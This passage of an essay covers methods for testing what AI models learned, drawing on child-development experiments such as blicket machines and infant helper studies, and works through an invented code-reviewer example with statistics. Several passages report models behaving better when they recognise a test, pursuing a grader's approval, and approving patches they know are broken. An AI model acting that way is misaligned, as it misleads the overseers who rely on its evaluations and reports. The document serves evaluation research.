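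The third group proposed tests but saw the results of different ones, and did much worse than people who simply watched. Samiei and colleagues conclude from this group that learners benefit from seeing the results of tests they chose, not from planning tests alone. But the mismatched results may have confused the group, which would make the condition a poor measure of the value of planning.

Choosing their own tests did not remove the adults' difficulty. Six language models also chose their own tests, in 24 games under each rule. These are the numbers who found both the right objects and the right rule:

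| Player | Conjunctive | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

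The paper emphasises that even strong models fell short of the best human explorers on conjunctive rules, but it defines those explorers as the people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did considerably better than the average adult, and its successful conjunctive games took slightly fewer tests on average than those of successful adults (10.4 compared with 11.2). The 24 games were four repeats of six puzzles, so small differences between models are unreliable, but the gap between the two rules is large for most models.

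Passive testing can't explain that gap, because these models chose which tests to run, as did the models in GX-Chen and colleagues' text game. Adults and models may both tend to expect disjunctive rules but still differ in how much they gain from running their own experiments.

No published blicket results appear to cover models from late 2026. The standard game with a few objects was already too easy for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and almost too easy for GPT-5, so it probably can't distinguish between newer models. The failures of GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 are not evidence that current models have the same limits. Tests of changing rules, unreliable machines and order effects would be more useful, although the published results on them come from a single model family.

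### Evidence in the prompt and goals from training

Nearly all of these studies test how well a trained system finds or interprets evidence, not what it learned to pursue during training. A model that learned to pursue a grader's approval could still score perfectly on a blicket test.

The disjunctive bias may well come from training, but it is about what kind of rule a model expects, not what the model pursues. A model could lose the bias completely, as the GPT-4o system seemed to when enough rules were sampled, and still pursue the same correlate as before.

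The reinforcement learners of 2022 are an exception because they were trained on blicket games. Training rewarded them equally for working out the answer from the tests and for recalling a familiar pattern. Holding back some machines from training made it possible to distinguish the two, and the agents' poor results on those machines suggest that they had learned to recall patterns.

Kosoy and colleagues describe an even simpler way for such training to go wrong. An agent rewarded for turning on the light does best by putting every block on the machine, which works every time without the agent learning which blocks matter. To detect this, a researcher could give the trained agent a machine that holds only two blocks. An agent that had learned to look for blickets would test different pairs, while one that had learned to cover the machine would have no basis for choosing which two blocks to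 use.

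## Ways a test result can mislead

A test result is evidence about what a system has learned only if other explanations for it are unlikely. A model may solve a blicket puzzle because it has seen the puzzle before, picked up an accidental clue, or used a different rule that gives the same answer. It may also fail because it misunderstood the wording of the question. Psychologists have run into all of these problems with children, and their solutions mostly work for AI systems too. Testing AI systems also raises a few problems that rarely come up with children.

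### Familiar puzzles

Language models, unlike young children, have read about experiments on four-year-olds. LaMDA cited blicket papers when it answered blicket questions, but familiarity with an experiment is usually harder to detect. The cognitive scientist Kozzy Voudouris gives the example of a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A character reads the label without looking inside, and the model has to say what the character thinks is in the bag. Several models correctly answered chocolate, but they gave the same answer when researchers made the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn. They may have learned the published story or relied on the label for some other reason. Either way, their correct answers to the original story didn't show that they could keep track of what someone else knows.

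Developers can now also generate blicket puzzles in bulk. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 programs that write reasoning problems for reinforcement learning and check the answers. One of them, "acre", writes blicket puzzles. In its published example, a yellow cylinder turns on the light, a red sphere doesn't, and the two together do. This is the one-cause task that Gopnik and her colleagues gave to children, with one joint trial instead of two. After three more results with other objects, the puzzle asks whether the yellow cylinder will turn on the light. The first result gives the answer, so a model could answer correctly by copying it.

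Other questions in this format would be harder. The possible answers are "on", "off" and "undetermined". In the same example, a metal sphere and a metal cylinder turn on the light together but never appear separately, so the right answer to a question about the sphere alone would be "undetermined". Reinforcement learning on such questions would reward a model for recognising confounded evidence, so its score on a later blicket test would partly reflect that training.

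The documentation for the *reasoning gym* library lists several projects that build on it, including NVIDIA's ProRL and a large open dataset called SYNTHETIC-2. Researchers can therefore no longer assume that a model hasn't been trained on blicket puzzles, though the list doesn't prove that any particular model has.

The program keeps writing new puzzles, so a model can't memorise the answers, but it can still learn the format and the kind of rule. The instructions in "acre" describe a blicket as an object that activates the detector, which suggests a disjunctive rule. A model with a lot of practice might expect this rule everywhere. Testing it on a machine with an unfamiliar rule, such as one that stays dark whenever a blicket is on it, would reveal the problem, whereas changing only the objects and the word "blicket" would not.

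Researchers can measure the effect of familiarity by changing details that shouldn't matter. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell describes an experiment with puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" She and Martha Lewis shuffled the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models they tested did substantially worse.

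In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) made a similar change to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as digits that stand for colours. When the researchers used symbols such as "?" and "&" instead, GPT-5.2's scores on one public set fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. They suggest that training on ARC had tied the model's skill to the digits. But digits might simply be easier for a language model to work with. Researchers could test this by making the same change to puzzles the model can't have seen before. If the scores fell as much, familiarity with ARC would not explain the drop.

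New puzzles are now easy to produce. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generated 1,600 ARC-style puzzles, each with ten test grids. The model with the highest average accuracy solved 63% of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Requiring all ten makes lucky answers much less likely to count, but it also penalises small slips. A model that knows a rule and applies it correctly 95% of the time would get all ten grids right only about 60% of the time. New puzzles also need checking. Mondorf and colleagues reviewed theirs by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

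### A cue that nobody noticed

Even a completely new puzzle can contain a clue that its designers overlooked, as Hans's questioners overlooked their own head movements. Such clues are hard to rule out, as a long dispute about infants shows.

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants aged 6 and 10 months a puppet trying to climb a hill. In some episodes a helper pushed the climber to the top, and in others a hinderer pushed it back down. Most infants then reached for the helper when offered both. They also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer. Infants showed no clear preference in control experiments that tested whether they simply liked upward movement. The researchers concluded that infants judge others by how they treat a third party.

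In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, Scarf and colleagues (2012) suggested that the infants might have liked a different cue, the climber's bouncing. In the original show, the climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper's push but never bounced after the hinderer's. Scarf's group made the climber bounce only with the helper, only with the hinderer, or with both. The infants tended to choose the character paired with bouncing, and they split evenly when the climber bounced with both.

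Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that the infants also had to see what the climber wanted. She kept the bounce and varied the climber's eyes. Infants preferred the helper when the eyes pointed towards the climber's goal, but not when they were loose. Bouncing therefore couldn't be the whole explanation, and the infants in the 2012 experiment may not have understood that the climber was trying to reach the top.

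Other laboratories had trouble finding the preference. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) twice failed to replicate a related study, in which a puppet struggled to open a box and 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the hill experiment with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. If the true rate were 75%, 16 or fewer infants would choose the helper in about 0.2% of such experiments. If it were 60%, this would happen in about 17%. The result is therefore strong evidence against a large preference but weak evidence against a small one. In 2024, a much larger replication of the 2007 study, across 37 laboratories, found no significant preference for the helper.

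The matter is not settled. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports that infants looked longer at a helper in a different scenario, involving a ball. The paper suggests that this scenario may produce a larger effect than the hill or the box, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching.

AI researchers can avoid part of this trouble because they can repeat a test hundreds of times before explaining the result, but they still have to find any cues that give away the answer. In a blicket prompt, for example, the true blicket might always come first in the list of objects, or the prompt might describe it in more detail. Researchers can prevent this by randomising the order and the descriptions. They can also remove the demonstrations and keep only the final question. If a model still beats chance, it must be using something other than the evidence.

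### The right answer from an unintended rule

Even without an accidental clue, two rules can give the same answer on a test. To see how often this happens, Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC whose 480 test cases each involve a basic concept such as "inside and outside". They asked three models for the finished grid and for the rule in words, and compared the rules with ones that people had given in an earlier study. Working from digits and with access to Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% that people achieved from pictures. These are the rules that accompanied correct grids:

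| | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead listed the number codes for the least common colours, sorted them and took the second smallest. This gave the correct colour, although the codes were arbitrary.

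The comparison with people is not entirely clear. People gave the intended rule 91% of the time if we leave out unclear and missing rules, but 74% if we count them as failures. The true rate is probably nearer 91%, since few of the rules that the researchers could classify were unintended or wrong. People also saw colours instead of digits, so they couldn't have used Claude's rule. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if they had to work from digits. Their argument that a high score doesn't show that a model used the intended concept does not depend on what people would do.

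The study's findings also depend on the model having used the rule it stated. The researchers found that the stated rule matched the model's grid in over 90% of the cases they examined, whether the grid was right or wrong. This is encouraging, but a model could find an answer one way and describe another rule that fits it. A distinguishing trial would avoid relying on the model's description. For the middle-colour puzzle, the researcher could use a row where the middle colour is not the second-smallest number.

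### Failure caused by the format

The same study shows how a score can underestimate a model's ability. When the models received images instead of digits, their accuracy fell sharply. Gemini produced the correct grid only 5.8% of the time but stated the intended rule 23.5% of the time. It often identified the transformation but couldn't carry it out, partly because the models had trouble reading a grid's size from an image.

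A test can require abilities other than the one it is meant to measure, which psychologists call task demands. Jean Piaget noticed that infants younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and he concluded that they don't know it still exists. Later researchers argued that infants may know this but forget about the toy or fail to coordinate the movements needed to get it.

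*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tested whether task demands affect weaker models more, as they seem to affect younger children more. The study used 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. One test used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the demanding version, the researchers asked the model which sentence was more grammatical. In the easier version, they checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability, so it didn't have to interpret a question. They also compared having models write an answer with having them choose one from a list.

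The models generally did better with the easier method, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. This trend was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and analogies, but not for trick questions in arithmetic. On the two tasks where the researchers checked, the gap also shrank as a single model was trained. A researcher who used only the demanding method might conclude that an ability suddenly appears at a certain size, when smaller models already partly had it.

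An easier test method can also make a model look better than it is. In the multiple-choice version of the trick questions, the model chose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, so guessing would be right half the time. The small models slightly favoured the correct answer, but when they could write anything, they were much more likely to give an answer that was neither of these. Their better multiple-choice scores are therefore weak evidence of hidden reasoning ability.

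Task demands can affect larger models' scores too. In *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado wrote 20 new problems like the tool problems of Yiu and colleagues, in which participants choose an unusual substitute for a missing tool. Because the problems were new, GPT-4o couldn't have memorised the answers. Under the same sampling settings, it scored about 73% when the prompt asked only for its choice and 85.0% when the prompt asked it to evaluate each object first, while people scored 85.8%. The simpler prompt had hidden much of the model's ability.

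Giving every model the same prompt can make a comparison unfair, because the prompt may suit some models better than others. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that handle images and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. In its preliminary tests, more detailed prompts could help larger models but often hurt smaller ones. A fairer comparison would test each model in several formats and include a capability control in each, to check that the model can handle the question. For example, a prompt could state which objects are blickets and then ask the usual question. If a model fails this version, its failure on the full puzzle is weak evidence about how it learns causes. Van Schijndel's practice trials with obvious answers served this purpose with children, while McCormack's control trials suggested that children's answers depended partly on how they understood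 the question.

### Recognising a test

A language model has read about AI evaluations and may recognise one, whereas a preschooler may try to please an experimenter but has little idea what the experiment is for. Research in 2025 found that leading models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use much better than chance. Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research that year indicated that models misbehave less when they think they are being tested. In the 2026 study of reward-seeking, the researchers suspected that the models' reasoning about the purpose of the test had distorted the prompt-based comparison of o3 checkpoints.

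A model that pursues a correlate in ordinary use might pursue the intended cause during a distinguishing trial because the trial looks artificial. This matters most when the test is for a goal that developers would disapprove of. More realistic materials help, as does comparing two conditions that look equally like a test. In the reward-seeking study, for example, both copies of a model faced the same coding tasks, so suspicion alone would not create a difference between them. Suspicion could still hide a difference if the model guessed what the researchers were measuring and adjusted its behavior.

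Researchers can also present the same task with and without signs that it is a test. A change in behaviour shows that recognising a test affects what the model does. Finding no change is less informative, because the model may have taken both versions for tests.

### One model with many prompts

There may be no single answer to which goal a model learned. A child can be inconsistent, but a child who returns for a second day of testing remembers the first and wants much the same things. A language model usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, and its instructions can give it a different role each time.

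Small changes to a prompt can also change a model's answers. Voudouris mentions a study in which extra blank space did so, and rewording the prompt had a similar effect in the experiments with conflict images. Answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Beger and colleagues gave each of their three models the same 48 test cases three times, and the models' rules fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of the cases the researchers could compare. The overall share of each category stayed fairly stable, so the study's overall percentages are more reliable than any single answer.

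A result from one prompt describes how a model behaves in that situation. To support a broader claim, a researcher has to repeat the test with different wordings, roles and tasks and report how much the results vary. If a model follows the grader in 90% of these versions, it is reasonable to say that it tends to follow graders. If the result depends on whether an instruction comes from the developer or the user, reporting that dependence is more accurate than reporting only an average.

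### What one answer says about a child

When a child takes block A off the machine to stop the music, psychologists assume without testing that she sees the blocks as lasting objects, remembers the last few seconds and solves the problem in roughly the way other children do. They can assume this because she is human and much other research describes children her age. These assumptions let them infer an ability from a few responses.

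A single success can have many explanations. Voudouris retells a story from the 1890s about a cat that opened a door by hanging from the handle and pressing the latch with its paw. The cat might have understood the latch, copied people or learned by trial and error. Watching it open the same door again would not help show which, but testing it on a slightly different door might, because a cat that understood latches could probably open it, while one that had learned by trial and error would probably fail.

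Language models have an even less familiar mix of abilities. Tan and colleagues found that GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question in one analysis correctly, yet all the models were close to chance at recognising a rotated shape. The models also found rotated 3D shapes easier than flat ones, whereas children found flat ones easier. A child who answered all the mathematics questions would very probably do better than chance with the shapes, but the same can't be assumed of a model, so researchers have to test each of its abilities separately.

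### Principles for better tests

Mitchell offers six principles for evaluating the abilities of AI systems, based on research with infants and animals:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in other things. An expression that looks like a happy smile on a monkey is actually a sign of terror.
2. Be sceptical of every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for other strategies that could produce the behaviour.
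3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Distinguish performance from competence, meaning what a system does on a test from what it is able to do.
6. Analyse errors and value negative results. For example, GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct output was an unlikely piece of text, a sign of its training to predict text.

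She considers the second principle perhaps the most important and says that AI researchers largely ignore it. Her example of how researchers in psychology apply it is the dispute over helpers and hinderers. Psychologists spend years testing each other's explanations, whereas AI conferences often dismiss such work as incremental.

The psychologist Michael Frank compares studying a language model to meeting an alien intelligence, and points out that developmental psychologists already study minds that can't simply explain themselves. Anna Ivanova has written a guide to what to do and what to avoid when giving language models cognitive tests. Sunayana Rane and colleagues apply principles from animal research to transitive inference, the ability to conclude that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C.

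Voudouris and colleagues also draw on animal research. Their group built the Animal-AI Environment, a virtual laboratory where agents face tests that need no language. They also try to infer separate abilities from results under varied conditions. If a self-driving car has driven on roads with different amounts of fog and numbers of bends, they can estimate how well it copes with each and predict how it will do on a foggy, winding road, which they could not do from a single average score.

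### Should researchers borrow children's tests at all?

One could argue that these problems are reason enough to give up on human tests. Researchers have checked that a test with construct validity for children measures what they think it does, but this work doesn't carry over to a system with a different training history. People who write exams for doctors, for instance, assume that candidates haven't memorised millions of pages of medical text. Mitchell gives this kind of human-centred assumption as one reason AI benchmarks often fail to predict real-world performance. By the same reasoning, a model that does as well as a four-year-old on a blicket test may have nothing else in common with one.

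I think this objection is right about norms and ages. A model that does perfectly in mathematics and guesses on rotated shapes has no meaningful mental age. The objection is much weaker against the controls. If two conditions differ only in what block A did alone, and a child, a horse or a neural network treats block B differently in each, then the evidence about A must have affected the learner's judgement of B.

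A test designed for children can mislead when used on AI systems, because psychologists chose its controls to exclude the mistakes they expected children to make. No child would sort colours by their code numbers, for example, so no test for children would check for this. Researchers therefore have to study how models fail and design new controls for those failures. They also need to check directly whether the test is valid for AI systems, for example by finding out whether models that do well on blicket machines are also better at tracing a software fault to its cause.

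### When similar behaviour suggests a similar mechanism

A model that passes all the controls and whose answers closely resemble children's might still reach them in a different way. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, ask when such a match supports a claim about mechanism. They focus on using AI models to explain human thinking, but their answer also applies to research on the models themselves.

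Shah, Warstadt and colleagues divide the comparison between models and humans into four steps: adapting the task for the model, stating how its outputs correspond to human responses, comparing the two, and repeating the comparison with other models or altered versions of the same model. The second step is easy to overlook. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, for example, treats a network's largest prediction error as the counterpart of looking time, and using the average error instead might have led to a different conclusion. The researchers therefore recommend trying more than one way of matching outputs to human responses where possible.

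A high overall match is weak evidence, because many mechanisms can produce the same average. It is stronger evidence when it appears in the conditions where competing theories disagree, and when simpler models don't show it. In backward blocking, for example, a learner's certainty about block B helps distinguish Bayesian inference from Van Hamme and Wasserman's rule, though both predict the same direction of change.

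Mondorf and colleagues looked inside models and found that they grouped ARC-style puzzles mostly by what happened to the objects, such as recolouring or moving them, rather than by the concepts the designers had in mind, such as "inside and outside". The models had therefore formed general categories, but the grouping alone doesn't show that they use these categories to find their answers.

To test whether part of a system is responsible for a behaviour, researchers have to change that part and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. If a network shows backward blocking after training that mixes in old examples (replay), they could train it again without those examples. If the effect disappears, it depended on replay, and the network's resemblance to a five-year-old is no evidence that it weighed one possible cause against another.

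## A complete test worked through with numbers

In this invented example, a software company trains a language model to review patches, which are proposed changes to a program. Each patch responds to a bug report, and the model should approve it if it fixes the bug and reject it otherwise. In the training data, 97% of the patches that fixed the bug also added tests (short programs that check whether the code works), and 97% of the patches that didn't fix it added none. The model gives the right verdict on about 94% of new patches of the same kind. A reviewer that looked only for tests would be right on 97% of them, so the model's score doesn't show whether it looks for fixes or for tests.

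Real AI reviewers also approve bad patches. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches at three levels of effort. The models accepted between 45% and 78% of the patches that passed a benchmark's tests but failed stricter ones. These rates show how often a reviewer accepts bad patches, but not which feature misled it.

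The invented model may have learned to look for the intended cause, a working fix, or for a correlate, new tests. It may use both, or it may be unable to recognise a fix. The company's engineers overlooked another candidate, the length of the patch, since adding tests makes a patch longer. Superficial features like this can affect a model's judgements. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) changed one detail of the prompt at a time without changing the code, and a distracting addition lowered one GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77% to 63%.

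### Four versions of every bug

The researchers collect 200 bugs with known fixes, recent enough that the model can't have seen them in training. For each bug, they write four patches: fixed with tests, fixed without tests, unfixed with tests, and unfixed without tests. The unfixed patches change the same part of the program but leave the bug in place. The fixed and unfixed versions come with the same tests. The model can read the patches but can't run them, because running them could show it that the tests fail. The researchers tell the model that tests are not required, because many human reviewers would reasonably send back a fix without them.

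The researchers also have to confirm which patches work. Shen and colleagues ran the tests on every patch three times. They still changed 11 of their 90 labels after checking whether each failing test measured something the bug report required. Wrong labels make a reviewer look less sensitive to the fix than it is. If 10% of the patches labelled unfixed worked, a true effect of 27 points would be measured as about 24.5.

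These are the model's approvals:

| | Tests added | No tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixed | 192 of 200 (96%) | 82 of 200 (41%) |
| Bug not fixed | 166 of 200 (83%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

Fixing the bug raises approval by 13 points when there are tests (from 83% to 96%) and by 36 points when there are none (from 5% to 41%). The average effect of the fix is (13 + 36)/2 = 24.5 points. Adding tests raises approval by 55 points when the bug is fixed and by 78 when it isn't, for an average of 66.5 points. The interaction is the change in one feature's effect when the other feature is present, which is 13 − 36 = −23 points for the fix and 55 − 78 = −23 points for the tests.

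Because each bug appears in all four versions, the researchers can also see which rule the model seemed to follow for each one:

| The model approved | Bugs |
|---|---|
| All four versions | 10 |
| The two versions with the fix | 26 |
| The two versions with tests | 110 |
| Every version with the fix, tests or both | 46 |
| Only the version with both | 0 |
| No version | 8 |

The model followed a disjunctive rule for 46 bugs, or 23%, and a conjunctive rule for none. The interaction is the conjunctive share minus the disjunctive share, which is 0 − 23 = −23 percentage points. A real model would probably also give a few patterns that make no sense, such as approving a patch without the fix and rejecting it with the fix. Counting these would give some idea of how much its verdicts vary by chance.

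### How precise the effects are

For yes-or-no results, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a rate p from n independent cases as √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 41% and 200 cases, this is √(0.41 × 0.59/200), or 3.5 points. The other three cells have standard errors of 1.4, 2.7 and 1.5 points. If every cell contained different bugs, the standard error of the interaction would be the square root of the sum of the four squares, or 4.8 points. The standard error of each average effect would be half that, or 2.4 points.

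The same bugs appear in every cell, so the researchers should calculate each effect bug by bug. For the effect of tests, a bug scores 1 if tests alone decided the verdict, 0.5 if either feature was enough, and 0 otherwise. The 200 scores have an average of 0.665 and a standard deviation of about 0.41. Dividing the standard deviation by √200 gives a standard error of 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

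| | Estimate | Standard error, different bugs | Standard error, same bugs | 95% interval, same bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the fix | 24.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 20 to 29 |
| Effect of tests | 66.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 61 to 72 |
| Interaction | −23 | 4.8 | 3.0 | −29 to −17 |

Using the same bugs makes the estimate of the interaction more precise, but not the estimates of the average effects. For a given bug, the model tends to approve both of the versions with tests or reject both, so the effect of tests varies more from bug to bug than it would if the two verdicts were unrelated.

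Miller also gives a formula for the smallest effect that a test is likely to detect. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. For the fix, that is 7 points, and halving it would take four times as many bugs.

### Checking the feature that the designers overlooked

Every patch with tests is longer than the matching patch without them, so length and tests are still confounded. To separate them, the researchers take the 200 patches with neither a fix nor tests and add documentation as long as the missing tests. Approval rises from 5% to 12%. Adding tests had raised it to 83%, so length accounts for roughly 7 points of that 78-point increase.

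If approval had instead risen to 80%, the model would mostly be responding to length, and the diagnosis that it relies on tests would be wrong. The original four approval rates would have been the same in either case.

The added material can itself affect the verdict, since a reviewer may dislike needless documentation, so the researchers should try more than one kind. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, a 2025 study of AI code judges, inserted a dummy function at the start of the code, which is one option. A patch with a single very short test would check the opposite case, where tests are present but add little length.

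### Whether the model can recognise a fix

For the capability control, the tester asks the model directly, in a new conversation, whether each of the 800 patches fixes the bug. The diagnosis depends on the model's answers.

| Answers to the direct question | Likely explanation of the approvals |
|---|---|
| About 92% correct in all four versions | The model can recognise a fix but gives tests more weight when it approves |
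| About 92% correct without tests, but "yes" to most unfixed patches with tests | The tests mislead the model about whether the bug is fixed |
| About 68% correct without tests, and less with them | The model is poor at recognising fixes, and tests are the best clue it has |

The first result resembles goal misgeneralization, because the model can do what its designers wanted but bases its approvals on something else. In the second, the model may have the intended goal of approving working fixes but misjudge which ones work. The third is better described as shortcut learning. Training on patches where the fix and the tests conflict might help with the first two, but a model that can't recognise a fix also needs more ability, or permission to run the code.

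The 68% figure is the average of two rates from the model's approvals: without tests, it approved 41% of the fixed patches and rejected 95% of the unfixed ones. If it then got only 50% on the direct question, the likely cause would be the question's wording. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a small model answered "yes" to every question about whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Its accuracy was 50%, but the probability it gave to "yes" over "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with a score of 0.887, where 0.5 would be chance. The researchers should therefore check these probabilities too, if they have access to them.

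Suppose the invented model gives the first pattern of answers. It approved 166 patches that had tests but did not fix the bug. When asked directly, it correctly answered that 150 of them did not fix the bug. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) uses the term "alignment issue" for cases where a model judges correctly but acts wrongly, and "cognitive issue" for cases where it does both wrong. By these definitions, 150 of the 166 approvals are alignment issues and the other 16 are cognitive issues.

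Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a different capability control for their simulated mouse, checking that it still did well in mazes where the two goals agreed and that it reached the corner capably in mazes where the goals conflicted. The code reviewer passes the equivalent check, since it approves 96% of patches with both features and 5% of those with neither. This result rules out a general breakdown but doesn't show that the model can recognise a fix when the other feature is absent.

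### What counts as one subject

A language model's answers usually vary a little, so the researchers might ask about each patch ten times. They would then have 8,000 verdicts, but still only 200 bugs and one model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) warns against pseudoreplication, which is treating dependent observations as independent. The safe method is to average the ten verdicts on each patch first.

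Miller calculates how much it helps to ask each question repeatedly when questions range evenly from ones a model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Ten answers per question reduce the variance by 60%, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. A 60% reduction would lower the standard error for the fix from 2.5 points to about 1.6. Treating all the verdicts as independent would wrongly give 0.8.

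Rewording a question doesn't create a new subject either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases, and all the answers to them as one unit.

Bugs can also resemble each other. If they come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + ρ(m − 1),

which *GYROval* (2026) gives in a discussion of tests of language models. With ten bugs from each of 20 projects and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the standard error for the fix rises from 2.5 points to 4.2. *GYROval* also notes that the usual corrections for grouping are too optimistic with fewer than about 50 groups. All the patches in the study by Shen and colleagues came from one project, Django, so it can't show how much results vary between projects.

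The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. Mishra and colleagues took one of their models that had learned to pick option A and asked it the same question about careers 50 times. It chose "Earning money by killing people" 84% of the time when this was option A, and never when they moved it to option B. The 95% interval for the 84% figure is 71% to 92%, but it covers only how this model would answer this question if asked again.

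The unit is the bug when the claim is about the invented reviewer, because the researchers want to know how the reviewer would treat other bugs. If the claim is about the company's training method, the unit is the training run, because testing one model on more bugs can't show what would happen if the company trained it again.

Results can differ widely between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. On sentence pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

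### Five training runs that disagree

The company therefore trains the reviewer four more times, changing only the random seed, and repeats the test:

| Run | Effect of the fix | Effect of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5 | 66.5 |
| 2 | 31 | 58 |
| 3 | 72 | 14 |
| 4 | 19 | 71 |
| 5 | 64 | 22 |

The effect of tests averages 46.3 points across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 26.4 points. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 11.8. With only five runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval is 14 to 79 points. Pooling the results as though they came from 1,000 independent bugs would wrongly give a standard error of about 1.3 points and an interval of roughly 44 to 49.

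Even the correct average is misleading, since no run had an effect near 46 points. Three runs relied mainly on tests and two mainly on the fix, so it is better to report each run and the count. The 95% interval for three out of five is about 23% to 88%, so the true share of runs that rely mainly on tests could be a minority or a large majority.

Studies of small networks can include many more runs. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained networks to judge whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. In 90% of the training examples, a network could get the right answer by checking only whether the largest number was odd or even. With one design, 23 of 30 runs learned the true rule well enough to answer perfectly when the two rules disagreed (95% confidence interval about 59% to 88%). With a simpler design, none of the 30 runs did.

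Chou and Hoang also found that the result depends on when in training a model is tested. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 runs reached a perfect score at some point, but 15 of these later fell back to nearly following the shortcut. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which checkpoint to test.

Comparing two training methods also takes several runs of each. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) compared language models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Some had first been trained on invented documents that presented such cheating as acceptable. The study used four or five runs per condition and scored each run for misaligned behaviour in other situations. Runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 and runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36, so the two ranges did not overlap.

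They then counted how many ways of dividing the same runs into two groups would produce a difference at least as large. This gave p = 0.008, the smallest value possible with so few runs. With only three runs of each method, there would be 20 ways to divide them, and at least two would be equally extreme, so p could not be below 0.1.

### Choosing a follow-up

Each of the earlier kinds of test can help explain why the first model responds to tests.

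The researchers could ask for a new action, as Gopnik and colleagues did when they asked children to stop the machine. They would give the model a patch with neither a fix nor tests and let it make one change so that the patch deserves approval. If the model fixes the bug, it can apply the intended standard when writing code, even though it doesn't when reviewing. If it adds tests, the correlate affects its writing too. The limit of one change matters because the model would otherwise probably do both, as a careful programmer would.

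To check for backward blocking, the company would continue training some copies of the model on patches that never include tests, rewarding them for approving the patches that work, and compare them with control copies. If the effect of included tests on approval fell more in the first group, rewarding the fix alone would have weakened the correlate. Otherwise, the company would need training patches where relying on the presence of tests loses reward.

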